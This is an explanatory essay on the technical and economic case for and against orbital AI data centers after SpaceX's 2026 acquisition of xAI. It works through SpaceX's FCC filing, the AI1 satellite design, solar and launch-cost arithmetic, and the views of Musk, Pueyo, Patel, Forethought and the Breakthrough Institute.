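# Could AI data centers work in orbit? The debate after the SpaceX–xAI merger

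## The merger and what SpaceX proposes to build

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips, draw power from their own solar panels and exchange data with Earth by laser or radio. On the ground, AI runs in large buildings that hold thousands of such chips and get electricity from the grid or on-site generators. Proposals to move some of this work into space predate 2026, but they became a very large corporate plan in early February that year. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, bought xAI, Musk's AI company, and gave computing in orbit as a main reason for the purchase.

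On 30 January, a few days before the merger, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite operators' use of radio frequencies, for permission to launch up to one million data-center satellites. By comparison, Starlink, its internet constellation, had roughly 10,200 working satellites according to the company's earnings call of 4 August (SpaceX, 2026). The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) says the new satellites would fly in low Earth orbit, where most satellites are, at heights between 500 and 2,000 km. They would be arranged in shells up to 50 km thick, and lasers would carry most of the data. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive the usual deployment deadlines and the bond that operators post as security in case they never build what they applied for. The FCC approved the constellation,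 which SpaceX now calls Starmind, on 25 November 2026, but in a narrower band of heights, 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

SpaceX's rivals in developing orbital data centers include Google, the start-up Starcloud and Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin. Smith (2026) reported in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, lists nine companies with plans for such centers, five of them American.

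### The deal and Musk's forecasts

SpaceX announced on 2 February that it had acquired xAI, which makes the language model Grok and owns the social network X. SpaceX paid in stock and did not disclose the terms, according to *xAI Blasts Off* (DeepLearning.AI). Most headlines gave the figure of $1.25 trillion, including *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). SatNews (2026) explained that this is the reported value of the two companies combined, not the price of xAI.

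Musk's stated reason for the merger was electricity. In the announcement, which Fortune (2026) quoted, he wrote that power plants on Earth could not meet AI's demand "even in the near term", and that satellites could draw on near-constant sunlight with low operating and maintenance costs. In the prospectus for its share sale, SpaceX said that it already builds reusable rockets and mass-produces satellites, and that xAI knows how to build AI. SatNews also mentioned the view that the deal was a bailout, and the accounts in the prospectus give this some support. The AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, while Starlink and the rest of the connectivity business made $4.4 billion. Both motives may have played a part, but they don't affect whether the satellites would work as Musk expects.

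Musk wrote on 2 February 2026 that within two to three years the cheapest way to generate AI compute (the industry's word for computing capacity) would be in space, IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Develop Space-Based AI* reported. That puts the crossover between February 2028 and February 2029. He gave a narrower range, 30 to 36 months, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. They recorded it before the deal was known and published it afterwards. Counting from the start of February 2026, that range runs from about August 2028 to February 2029, so the two forecasts have the same outer limit. Both require more than working satellites, because a unit of computing would have to cost less in orbit than on the ground, with the rocket included.

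The announcement also came with quantities. Musk's sum, in IBTimes UK's account, starts from a million metric tons of satellites a year and assumes that each ton carries 100 kilowatts (kW) of computing:

1,000,000 tons × 100 kW per ton = 100,000,000 kW = 100 gigawatts (GW) of new capacity a year

SpaceX says its computers on the ground, including the Colossus sites that xAI built, had a total rated power draw of 1.4 GW at the end of June 2026. The company is relying on Starship, a large rocket it intends to make fully reusable, to lift a million tons a year. SatNews reported targets of nearly one flight an hour and 200 tons per flight, or about 1.75 million tons a year. Musk saw a path from there to 1,000 GW a year, and later to satellites made on the Moon, though the lunar plan cannot affect a forecast for 2028 or 2029.

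### The parts and the orbit

A data center in space needs power, chips, cooling and a data connection, just as one on the ground does, but it has to carry all of them on one frame. Solar panels supply electricity to the chips, which turn practically all of it into heat. A satellite has no air around it to carry that heat away, so it needs radiators, which are surfaces that shed heat as infrared light. This is the only way to lose heat steadily in a vacuum. The chassis, which engineers call the bus, holds everything together and contains the batteries, the thrusters and the equipment that keeps the panels pointed at the Sun.

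In its application, SpaceX described a mesh of laser links through which the new satellites would pass data to one another and to Starlink satellites, which would then send it to ground stations. A user's request would travel up by radio to a Starlink satellite and across by laser to a data-center satellite, and the answer would come back the same way. The new satellites would use their own radios mainly for tracking and commands, so they would not need the large antennas of an internet satellite.

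The amount of sunlight the panels get depends on the orbit. An ordinary satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and spends up to about a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow. A sun-synchronous orbit passes close to the poles, and its plane turns by about one degree a day, which keeps it at a fixed angle to the Sun throughout the year. In the dawn-dusk version, Smith explained, the satellite crosses the equator at about 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. local time. It therefore follows the line between day and night, and its panels are in sunlight almost all the time.

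TechSpot (2026) gave 600 km as the height for SpaceX's first design. At that height, a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit still passes through the Earth's shadow for about three months around one of the solstices, for up to about 20 minutes of each 97-minute trip around the Earth. While in shadow, it must run on batteries or slow its chips down. SpaceX also applied for orbits tilted at 30 degrees to the equator, where satellites pass through shadow on nearly every trip and get much less energy from the same panels.

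### AI1, the first design

In February, SpaceX had not yet shown the public a design for its million satellites, and Mogensen noted in *Scientific American* how few details the company had offered. The first design, AI1, appeared on 8 June in a 30-minute video on X, three days before SpaceX's first public sale of shares. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* describes the timing as deliberate. The video included a rendering with specifications, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026). These are design figures that nobody has measured in flight. Most of them also appear on SpaceX's project page, *Starmind*.

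| AI1 | Figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average computing power | 120 kW | Electricity the chips can draw continuously |
| Peak computing power | 150 kW | The most they can draw in a burst |
| Wingspan | 70 m | Tip to tip, with the solar panels open |
| Height | 20 m | Top to bottom, with everything unfolded |
| Specific power | 70 kW per ton | Computing power for each ton of satellite |
| Mass | About 1.7 to 2.1 tons | Worked out from the figures above; SpaceX lists none |

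News reports describe AI1 as either a 120 kW or a 150 kW satellite. According to Quartz (2026), the design averages 120 kW and peaks at 150 kW. Both figures measure the electricity supplied to the chips. The amount of computing this provides depends on the chips used.

Musk compared an AI1 to a single rack, the cabinet that holds chips in a ground data center. An Nvidia GB300 rack is rated at 140 kW, so one AI1, with a wingspan greater than a Boeing 747's, does the work of about one rack. SpaceX would need between 9,300 and 11,700 AI1s, roughly the number of satellites in Starlink, to match the 1.4 GW it already had on the ground in June. The full million satellites would supply 120 GW, enough for tens of millions of advanced AI chips and perhaps as many as 100 million, according to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026).

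The solar panels look unremarkable apart from their size. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* gave their output as 150 kW in total and 250 watts per square meter, which implies about 600 square meters of panel. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so the panels need to convert only 18% of it, a lower share than good rooftop panels convert. But the chips can also draw 150 kW, which would leave no power at peak for the pumps, lasers and steering. Either batteries cover the bursts or one of the figures is rounded.

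Tesla North (2026) described the rest of the satellite as using simplified technology from the third-generation Starlink satellite. A central module would hold the chips, and liquid would carry the heat out through radiators that unfold in orbit.

SpaceX says on its Starmind page that its design will accept chip modules from any supplier, and it plans to make its own chips in a joint factory with Tesla. By August, however, Musk had told investors on the earnings call that SpaceX would build the first satellites exclusively on Nvidia hardware. Each satellite would be in essence an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72, an Nvidia machine that links 72 AI chips so closely that they work almost as one. He expected the redesign to be simpler and cheaper than the normal rack, so he wanted to install it on the ground as well. Any savings on the computer would therefore also lower the cost of ground data centers,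 and would do little to help orbital ones overtake them.

Of all the figures for AI1, specific power probably matters most to the argument about cost. It is the computing power a satellite provides for each kilogram of its mass, and AI1's 70 kW per ton is the same as 70 watts per kilogram. Rockets lift kilograms and customers buy computing, so the figure converts one into the other:

launch cost per watt = launch price per kilogram ÷ watts per kilogram

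The first published design, the AI1, provides 70 watts of computing per kilogram, 30% less than the 100 watts Musk assumed in February. A million tons of AI1s would therefore add 70 GW, rather than the 100 GW based on his assumption. At an illustrative launch price of $1,000 per kilogram, putting one watt of computing into orbit would cost about $14 with the AI1, compared with $10 under Musk's assumption. Later designs may well do better, since SpaceX told the FCC that it planned several versions of the hardware.

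A satellite that holds one rack suits inference better than training. Training builds a model by having thousands of chips adjust the same enormous set of numbers together, so they have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A single rack can often do that alone, with little data to exchange beyond the questions and answers. SpaceX describes AI1 as a satellite that computes on board and beams back the results, which sounds like inference.

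SpaceX is building the Gigasat Factory in Bastrop, Texas, and plans to produce thousands of the satellites there "starting as soon as late 2027". On the August call Musk said he expected the first launches in 2027. Executives had been more cautious in private. The June news item *SpaceX plans to launch a demonstration of space AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026) cites two people who attended investor presentations and said SpaceX had spoken of a preliminary demonstration by the end of 2027. These dates are compatible if the first flights are tests and large numbers of satellites follow in 2028, but they leave very little time for Musk's forecast to come true. If the first AI1 flies in the last days of 2027, his window of two to three years would open about a month later and close a year after that.

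The schedule also depends on Starship, which by August had made two successful flights in its latest version but had not yet placed a working satellite in orbit. SpaceX told investors in the prospectus that problems with Starship would delay its computers in space. It also warned them, as Reuters reported and Via Satellite's *Daily News Feed* (2026) repeated in July, that computing in orbit is technically complex and unproven, and may never become commercially viable.

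## The case for computing in orbit: Musk and Tomas Pueyo

Musk makes two separate claims for putting data centers in orbit. The first is that solar panels produce so much more energy in space that, once rockets are cheap, computing there will cost less than on the ground. The second is that AI will soon need more electricity than anyone on Earth can add, at any price. Either claim, if true, would be enough to justify orbital data centers, as *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, explains, and either could be false even if the other is true.

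If Starship becomes as cheap as Musk hopes, orbit could win on price even if power companies on Earth build all the plants AI needs. If Starship stays expensive but local opposition and slow permits hold up construction on the ground, AI companies might pay extra to compute in orbit. The technology analyst Ben Thompson comes close to this second view in Stratechery's *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space*. He thinks that building on Earth is cheaper and easier, other things being equal, but that demand for computing could grow until there is nowhere left to build there.

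Musk tends to move from arguing about the availability of energy to arguing about cost. Patel began the interview he published as *Elon Musk* by asking why anyone would leave Earth to save on energy, which is a small part of a data center's cost. Musk answered that the issue was the availability of energy. A few minutes later, he predicted that orbit would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI".

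### The supply claim

Musk told Patel that the output of AI chips is growing almost exponentially, while electricity output outside China is nearly flat. The United States uses about half a terawatt (500 GW) on average, so a terawatt of data centers would use twice as much electricity as the whole country does now. He expected chips to pile up by the end of 2026 because their owners could not power them. By June, however, power and data-center space were available and chip factories could not keep up, according to *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

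He also forecast that within five years SpaceX would launch a few hundred gigawatts of AI capacity a year, more than the total then running on Earth. The company's prospectus has a lower goal of 100 GW a year, and the passage that Nishball and colleagues quote gives no firm date for it. Even 100 GW, running continuously for a year, would use about a fifth of the electricity the United States generated in 2025.

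Musk has put the claim more mildly in writing. According to the merger announcement, which Mogensen quoted, Earth cannot meet AI's demand "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment". Someone could accept this and still decide that the harm was worth bearing. Several of the obstacles Musk listed for Patel are political. He agreed that xAI's Colossus site would be much easier to run on solar power without American tariffs on imported panels, which he put at several hundred percent.

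Tomas Pueyo, who writes the newsletter Uncharted Territories, thinks politics is central to the bet on orbital computing. In *SpaceX + xAI Merger, IPO, Data Centers and Moon Base*, Pueyo argued that AI companies have enough money to get past any bottleneck that money can remove. The remaining bottlenecks will be permits and political decisions, and energy depends on both.

In the long run, the supply claim is hard to dispute. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output. Musk told Patel that capturing a millionth of that output would yield roughly 100,000 times the electricity humanity now generates, but his figure was far too low. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a 2025 paper by Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, puts the Sun's output at more than 100 trillion times humanity's electricity production, so a millionth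 would be more than 100 million times. But this limit is too distant to affect where AI companies should build in 2029.

### Why a panel produces about five times as much

The price claim starts from sunlight. Above the atmosphere, a panel facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts per square meter. At sea level, under a clear sky with the Sun overhead, it receives about 1,000, because the air absorbs and scatters the rest. Night, clouds, dust and low winter sun then reduce what a solar farm delivers over a year. Engineers express this as a capacity factor, the average output divided by the maximum. Large American solar farms averaged about 25% from 2014 through 2017, according to government figures in Quartz (2026). The comparison per square meter is then:

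ground: 1,000 W × 25% = 250 W on average

orbit: 1,361 W × nearly 100% = about 1,361 W on average

1,361 ÷ 250 = 5.4

These figures measure sunlight, but orbit has the same advantage in electricity if a panel converts the same share of sunlight there as on the ground. A typical American solar farm would need about 3,300 square meters of the same panel material to produce as much electricity as AI1's 600 square meters.

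Some people cite much lower figures because they compare only the strength of the sunlight when both panels are in full sun. Patel wrote that panels in space get about 40% more, while the numbers above give 36%. Quartz reported that the atmosphere blocks 25 to 30% of sunlight, and Musk says about 30%. A 25% loss means a panel in space gets 33% more light than one on the ground, and a 30% loss means it gets 43% more, so these estimates are consistent with the first two. None of them accounts for night on the ground, which gives orbit most of its advantage.

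Google's figure is higher, at up to eight times. In the paper it means the energy a panel receives in a year, compared with a panel at middle latitudes on Earth. In the announcement, Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, shortened this to "up to 8 times more productive than on earth", and the latitude dropped out. Nearly all of the difference between five and eight comes from the choice of site on the ground, as the capacity factors in Quartz's article show:

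| Site on the ground | Capacity factor | Advantage of constant sunlight in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona average | 29.1% | 4.7 times |
| California average | 28.4% | 4.8 times |
| US average | About 25% | 5.4 times |
| Topaz Solar Farm, California, 2023–2025 | 19.8% | 6.9 times |
| Cloudy northern site | 15% | 9.1 times |

If a solar panel produces eight times as much energy in orbit as on the ground, the ground panel has a capacity factor of 17%. Forethought uses a more cautious estimate of three to five times the output at a good site on the ground. By the same arithmetic, three times would require a capacity factor of 45% on the ground, far above Arizona's.

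Panels in orbit also lose some output. In a dawn-dusk orbit, they pass through Earth's shadow for up to 20 minutes at a time during a three-month eclipse season. Even if every pass lasted the full 20 minutes, they would lose only about 5% of the year's sunlight. Heat reduces their output more. By Quartz's figures, a typical silicon panel produces 10 to 15% less than its rating at 60°C, the temperature Pueyo calculated for panels in orbit. Together, the two losses reduce 5.4 to about 4.5, so "about five" is a fair round number.

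It is fair only for the dawn-dusk orbit, though. Nishball and colleagues estimate that most Starlink satellites are in sunlight about 60% of the time. If satellites in SpaceX's tilted orbits were in sunlight for a similar share of the time, the advantage would fall to a factor of 3.3.

Musk and Pueyo both say that an orbital data center needs no batteries. Beals wrote more carefully that it needs fewer. An AI1 drawing 120 kW would need about 40 kilowatt-hours of storage to keep computing through 20 minutes of shadow, less than many electric car batteries hold. A solar-only data center of the same size on the ground would need about 1,700 kilowatt-hours to get through a 14-hour winter night, and more to cover cloudy days. Orbit therefore removes almost all of the battery, which may affect the cost as much as the stronger sunlight does.

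### From more energy to lower cost

Musk concludes that solar power is ten times cheaper in space than on the ground. He told Patel that Chinese solar cells cost 25 to 30 cents per watt of rated output. On the ground, at a capacity factor of 25%, that is about $1.10 for each watt delivered around the clock. In constant sunlight in orbit, it is about 20 cents, which gives his factor of five. He then doubles that factor because the ground system also needs batteries, which implies a ground cost of about $2.20 and a saving in orbit of about $2 per continuous watt.

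Launching one watt of AI1 would use up $1.43 of that saving at $100 per kilogram, and at $1,000 per kilogram it would cost about seven times the whole saving. Musk himself says orbit wins "the moment your cost of access to space becomes low". His rough estimate understates the saving by omitting land, mounting and cooling on the ground, and overstates it by omitting the cost of building the rest of the satellite.

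The same advantage partly supports the supply claim. Musk said SpaceX and Tesla are working toward making 100 GW of solar cells a year. On American solar farms, those cells would support about 25 GW of round-the-clock computing, compared with up to 136 GW in constant sunlight in orbit. That is a good reason to launch the panels if the world runs short of solar factories before it runs short of rockets.

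### Pueyo's satellite, part by part

Pueyo had not checked Musk's numbers when he first wrote about the merger. Replying to readers of Uncharted Territories, he called heat the biggest physical obstacle and said he was just repeating Musk's answer to it. He published his own study, *Can We Build AI in Space?*, on 18 February 2026. He warned that the study, his first work on the subject, must contain mistakes, but he doubted they would change the conclusion.

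He starts with a data center on land that runs on its own solar panels and batteries, then removes or lightens everything he can, because a rocket has to lift every kilogram.

Pueyo first removes the batteries, which he estimates make up more than half the weight, because constant sunlight makes them unnecessary. He acknowledges that the dawn-dusk orbit has limited room and that a rocket flying toward the poles gets little help from Earth's rotation. Both he and Musk mention much higher orbits, outside most of Earth's shadow, as an alternative. SpaceX could not use them under its November license, which only covers altitudes up to 1,002 km.

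The panels are the next place to save weight, since they account for about a third of a Starlink satellite's weight. On the ground, a panel weighs 10 kg per square meter or more because it needs glass, a frame and mountings to survive wind and hail. Pueyo thinks a panel in space can weigh 1 kg per square meter or less. It also produces five times the energy, so the panel weight per unit of energy would fall about fiftyfold. At 1 kg per square meter, AI1's panels would weigh around 600 kg, or about a third of the satellite's weight, which fits the size and power SpaceX has published for it.

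The chips are light for their price. Pueyo estimates that one AI chip, with its share of memory, cooling and other equipment, costs about $56,000 and weighs 16 kg. Launching 16 kg costs about $24,000 today. At the $100 per kilogram he expects from Starship, it would cost $1,600, or about 3% of the hardware's price.

This leaves out the panels and the rest of the satellite, but AI1's design suggests that the argument still holds when they are included. If AI1 carries 72 chips, like the Nvidia machine Musk described in August, the whole satellite weighs 24 to 30 kg per chip. Launching it would cost $2,400 to $3,000 per chip at Pueyo's future price, only about 5% of his $56,000. At today's price, it would cost $36,000 to $45,000 per chip, nearly as much as the computer.

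Pueyo also drops most of the shielding, because he thinks AI models tolerate occasional errors, and he expects tests on the ground to weed out the chips that would fail early. He removes the last heavy item, the separate radiators, because he calculates that the fronts and backs of the solar panels can radiate all the heat. SpaceX, however, gave AI1 separate radiators.

This leaves a set of thin panels with chips, thrusters and a small communications system. Pueyo concludes that data centers in space are "already in the ballpark" of the cost of those on land and might soon be cheaper. His cost comparison is in the paywalled half of the article, and nobody seems to have repeated its figures publicly.

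In Forethought's published model, one gigawatt of computing over five years costs $35.0 billion in orbit if launch costs $100 per kilogram, and $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram. The same computing costs between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion on the ground. Using 2026 prices and technology, Nishball and colleagues found orbit more than four times as expensive as the ground. It is therefore reasonable to say that orbit would be "in the ballpark" if Starship flights become cheap, but not that it is "already" there.

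### Price, weight and lifetime

Musk and Pueyo both rely on cheap launches, light satellites and chips that keep working without repair. Pueyo expects $100 per kilogram, about a fifteenth of today's price, and an average chip life of about five years. Musk assumes 100 watts of computing per kilogram of satellite. He did not give Patel a lifetime for the chips, but he said that they are quite reliable once they have passed their early tests. All these assumptions enter the launch bill together:

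launch cost per watt per year = price per kilogram ÷ (watts per kilogram × years of service)

| Case | Price per kg | Watts per kg | Years | Launch cost per watt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's weight, Pueyo's price and lifetime | $100 | 100 | 5 | $0.20 |
| AI1 | $100 | 70 | 5 | $0.29 |
| AI1 with shorter-lived chips | $100 | 70 | 3 | $0.48 |
| AI1 at today's launch price | $1,500 | 70 | 5 | $4.29 |

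American data centers spend $0.57 to $3.00 per watt per year on power, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. With Starship at $100 per kilogram, launching an AI1 would cost less than the low end of that range, even if its chips lasted only three years. At $200 per kilogram and five years of service, the launch alone would cost $0.57 per watt per year, as much as the cheapest power on the ground, and SpaceX would still have to pay for the panels and radiators.

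## The case for later, or not at all: CNN's experts, Dwarkesh Patel and the Breakthrough Institute

Most critics of the plan accept that a solar panel produces several times as much energy in orbit as on the ground. They doubt that the extra energy will cover the cost of the satellite and the rocket by February 2029, the latest date in Musk's forecast. Engineers and bank analysts mostly expect that to take until the 2030s. Dwarkesh Patel thinks most computing will stay on Earth unless several unlikely things happen together. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that promotes technological solutions to environmental problems, wants AI companies to fix their power supply on the ground instead.

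### Feasible, but in the 2030s

On 4 February 2026, two days after the merger announcement, CNN published Isidore's mostly sympathetic article, *Elon Musk's bold new plan to put AI in orbit*, under a headline that went on to defend the idea as less crazy than it seems. Much of the article describes the problems with data centers on Earth, including rising electricity bills, heavy water use and local opposition to new buildings. It also mentions that Google and others were pursuing orbital data centers.

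The article's evidence on cost supports Musk much less than its headline does. Deutsche Bank estimated that orbital data centers would not "reach close to parity" with the ground until well into the 2030s. According to Tiger Brokers' *Not Science Fiction!*, the bank's model puts the cost of a one-gigawatt center in orbit today at no less than seven times the cost on the ground. Even close to parity, orbit would be slightly more expensive, whereas Musk expects it to be the cheapest place of all. But the bank's analysts did not think the idea impossible, and wrote in January that the challenges "seem to be engineering constraints as opposed to physics".

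David Bader, a professor of data science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more optimistic. He told CNN that two or three years "may be a stretch" but that he could believe in regular deployment within three to five years. That range runs from February 2029, the latest date in Musk's forecast, to February 2031.

Bader and Deutsche Bank gave dates several years apart, but for different milestones. Bader was forecasting when companies would routinely use orbital data centers, and the bank was forecasting when those would cost nearly the same as data centers on the ground. A company that could not get electricity on Earth might pay extra to run satellites in 2030. Bader leaned toward Musk's claim about supply, calling it "a necessity" to look to space because AI's demand for power is outpacing what utilities can generate.

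Two weeks later, Goldman (2026) interviewed engineers and analysts for the Fortune article *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*. They expected small pilot projects by 2030, but nothing near the size of a ground data center. Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of Starship's Raptor engine at SpaceX and now runs Portal Space Systems, called using solar energy in orbit "a no-brainer" as a goal. But he thought a properly working system would take at least three to five years, with mass production coming after 2030. Josep Miquel Jornet, an electrical engineer at Northeastern University, pictured three to five satellites that together "look like a tiny data center". If they were AI1s, they would do the work of three to five racks. Kathleen Curlee, who studies the American space economy at Georgetown University, did not think even 2035 was possible.

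Some of the experts' numbers were too favorable to the plan. Boon Ooi of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute told Fortune that a gigawatt in space would take roughly one square kilometer of solar panels, which he considered very heavy and expensive to launch. About 1.36 GW of sunlight falls on a square kilometer in orbit, so the panels would have to convert almost three-quarters of it to electricity. At the 250 watts per square meter reported for AI1, a gigawatt would take four square kilometers.

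Later forecasts are no closer to Musk's. In June, Nishball and colleagues predicted parity in the late 2030s, though they thought some orbital data centers could be viable sooner. In November, Karen Howard of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, told Newsweek that orbital centers large enough to replace big ones on the ground would come in the mid-2030s. Giella (2026) noted in the same article, *Data centers in space*, that small-scale processing on single satellites is already available. By November SpaceX had published a design and raised a record sum from investors, but neither lowers the cost of a launch.

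Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, described a paper in which Slava Turyshev, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, finds that physical constraints prevent operators from making full use of the Sun's free energy and the chips' processing power. Tomaswick sums up the necessary technology as a long way off, which is also a forecast of "later", although Turyshev's finding seems at first to contradict Deutsche Bank on whether physics is the problem.

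Physics and engineering problems are also harder to separate than they sound. No law of physics forbids a satellite with 600 square meters of panels for each rack, but physics sets the minimum size of the panels and radiators for a given amount of computing. Larger panels and radiators weigh more and cost more to launch, so a design can be physically possible and still be a bad purchase for another ten years.

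Sam Altman, who runs xAI's competitor OpenAI, used the harshest language but gave a similar forecast. He called the idea "ridiculous" in the current landscape but said it would make sense someday, according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. Samaa TV's *Sam Altman slams Musk's space data plan* gives his reasons as the cost of launches and the difficulty of repairing chips in space. Altman did not expect orbital data centers to matter at scale this decade. In the summer of 2025, he had considered buying the rocket company Stoke Space to pursue them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Isidore cited.

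### Patel's three conditions

Patel published his notes on orbital data centers alongside the interview with Musk, and told readers to assume that all the numbers were wrong. His main objection is that energy is a small part of what a data center costs. He estimates that energy makes up only about 15% of the total cost of ownership, which covers buying, housing, powering and running the computers over their whole life, while chips make up around 70%.

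An orbital data center needs the same chips as one on the ground. If its electricity were free and nothing else changed, it would cost 15% less. To make orbit cheaper, the launch, the panels and the rest of the satellite would have to cost less than the company saved on electricity, land and buildings. So Patel finds it hard to imagine orbit becoming much cheaper, even if it becomes viable.

Delay is also expensive because chips make up most of a data center's cost. Patel describes a process in which a company would run the chips on the ground for a few hundred hours to find the bad ones, then take the racks apart, pack the chips into satellites and launch them. The chips would do no useful work for most of this time. If the process took six months longer than installing the chips in a building, and chips have a useful life of five years, the company would lose a tenth of what it paid for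 them. That is 7% of the cost of the whole data center, or nearly half of what free electricity would save.

One of Patel's readers replied that the 15% is what electricity costs a company that already has its land and permits. The reader estimated that a gigawatt of round-the-clock solar power needs about 45 square miles, plus storage. The first site might be flat, sunny desert with a friendly local government, but each later one would have less sun, longer transmission lines and more lawsuits. By this argument, orbital data centers would become cheaper than those on Earth if the cost of each new site on the ground rose far enough and quickly enough.

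The objection is sound in principle, but the price of power would have to rise a lot. If a ground data center costs 100 units, 15 of them for energy, and an orbital one costs 130, the two would cost the same only if the price of energy on the ground tripled, to 45 units. A smaller rise would be enough if other changes narrowed the gap.

For most computing to move to space, Patel thinks three things would have to be true:

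- Power generation on Earth hits a ceiling, or AI's demand outruns every source of power on the ground.
- Chip production grows faster than anyone expects, so that companies have chips but no electricity for them.
- Starship flies thousands of times a year. By Patel's rough count, putting up 100 GW in a year would take about 10,000 launches.

He doubts the first two in combination. Chip factories are the most complicated manufacturing plants ever built, and solar panels are simple by comparison. He thinks the industry is unlikely to learn to make a terawatt's worth of advanced chips and then fail to cover enough of Nevada or the United Arab Emirates with panels. Evidence from 2026 supports him so far, since chips were scarcer than power by June, according to Nishball and colleagues.

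Patel did not estimate how likely his three conditions are. If each had an even chance and they were independent, there would be a one-in-eight chance of all three coming true. The real odds would be somewhat better than multiplying the separate odds gives, because a large supply of chips would itself use up the spare power on the ground.

These conditions apply only to most computing moving to orbit. For orbital data centers to be viable at all, Patel requires only cheap launches and some way to repair chips in space. Forethought requires even less. In its model, orbit could become competitive at around $100 per kilogram if servers and cooling systems also get modestly lighter, and might save money at $50 if they get much lighter, even against an optimistic estimate of how fast companies can build on Earth. Patel and Forethought therefore disagree about whether Earth has to run short of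 power first, and the answer depends mostly on how cheap Starship becomes.

### Why Musk might bet on it anyway

Patel argues that Musk is staking so much on such demanding conditions because xAI has little to lose. He regards the AI race as winner-take-all and says xAI is not in first place. If Earth can supply enough power, xAI is one of several competing labs and probably loses, whether or not it planned for orbit. If power on Earth runs short, xAI's rivals have to compete for turbines and grid connections, while xAI has all the power it wants because SpaceX is the only company able to launch at that scale. It makes sense for xAI to prepare for a shortage, since that is the case in which planning for orbit changes the result.

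Patel points out that SpaceX has created demand for its own rocket before. Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, and Starlink, which now provides much of the demand for that rocket, began launching in 2019. Orbital data centers could give Starship the same kind of steady business.

This reasoning would justify the bet even if Musk thought it would probably fail, so outsiders can infer little about the odds from his commitment. It also fits xAI better than the merged company, because SpaceX's shareholders own a profitable internet business as well as a struggling AI laboratory and so have something to lose. Forethought sees a public risk in the merger, because one company that controls both the cheapest route to orbit and a leading AI laboratory could gain a great deal of power.

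SpaceX is also expanding its data centers on Earth. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, discussed the company's plans at a Goldman Sachs conference in September. *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (Griessel, 2026) reports that SpaceX aims to have 5 to 10 GW of data centers on the ground by 2027, at least three and a half times what it had in June 2026. This suggests that SpaceX either doesn't think it is close to the limit of growth on Earth or is building quickly before it reaches that limit.

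### The Breakthrough Institute: fix the ground

The Breakthrough Institute's magazine, Breakthrough Journal, published *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* between the February merger and the June share sale, which the essay describes as upcoming. It calls large orbital data centers "science fiction" unless engineers overcome "moonshot-level hurdles". It lists three things nobody can yet realistically do at commercial scale: protect the chips from radiation, keep the computers running for an acceptable share of the time, and supply new parts. It also claims that operators would have to launch three copies of every chip to catch errors.

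The most distinctive part of the institute's argument concerns replacing chips. The institute estimates that chips used to train AI models last only two to three years. Nvidia now releases a new generation every year. On the ground, a company can replace the chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling, but in orbit it would have to launch new satellites, including their solar panels and radiators. The old satellites could still run inference, but they would occupy the dawn-dusk orbits that every operator wants.

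Much of this criticism concerns training, where one failure can stop thousands of chips. The institute assumes that Musk has training in mind, but AI1 suits inference, where a failed satellite loses only its own work. The essay's case against training in orbit may be right, but it mostly doesn't apply to SpaceX's actual design. The point about replacement is more relevant, because inference companies also want newer and more efficient chips.

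The institute does accept a smaller role for computers in space. A satellite photographing the Earth can collect terabytes of raw data, but it passes over a given ground station for only a few minutes at a time and can send down only a few gigabytes on each pass. At five gigabytes a pass, one terabyte would take 200 passes. A computer on board could, for example, find the boundary of a wildfire and send only that. Engineers call this edge computing because it processes data near its source.

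Few people on either side object to this. Tim Farrar, a satellite consultant who is otherwise skeptical of Musk's plan, told Via Satellite's *The Opportunities and Risks of SpaceX's xAI Deal* (2026) that such work could be really important for some defense projects. In August, Analysys Mason's *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* listed sending less data down as one of the operators' aims. The consulting firm BCG sees a larger role, estimating that satellites could capture 10 to 15% of the global AI data center market by 2040, but it advises companies to treat orbit as an addition to data centers on the ground, not a replacement.

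The Breakthrough Journal essay recommends supplying most of AI's power on Earth, through investment and reform of the rules for permits and grid connections. It asks why Musk does not invest in companies that make gas turbines, large transformers and substation equipment. It also criticizes him, Patel and Collison for talking about covering Nevada in solar panels but never mentioning new nuclear plants.

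Musk and the Breakthrough Institute both name turbines, tariffs and long waits for a grid connection as obstacles on Earth. Musk concludes that it will be easier to build in orbit, and told Patel that people from the software world were about to get "a hard lesson in hardware". The institute applies the remark to his own plan, since rockets and satellites are hardware too. But its advice depends on turbine factories and permit reforms arriving sooner than cheap launches, and it does not show that they would.

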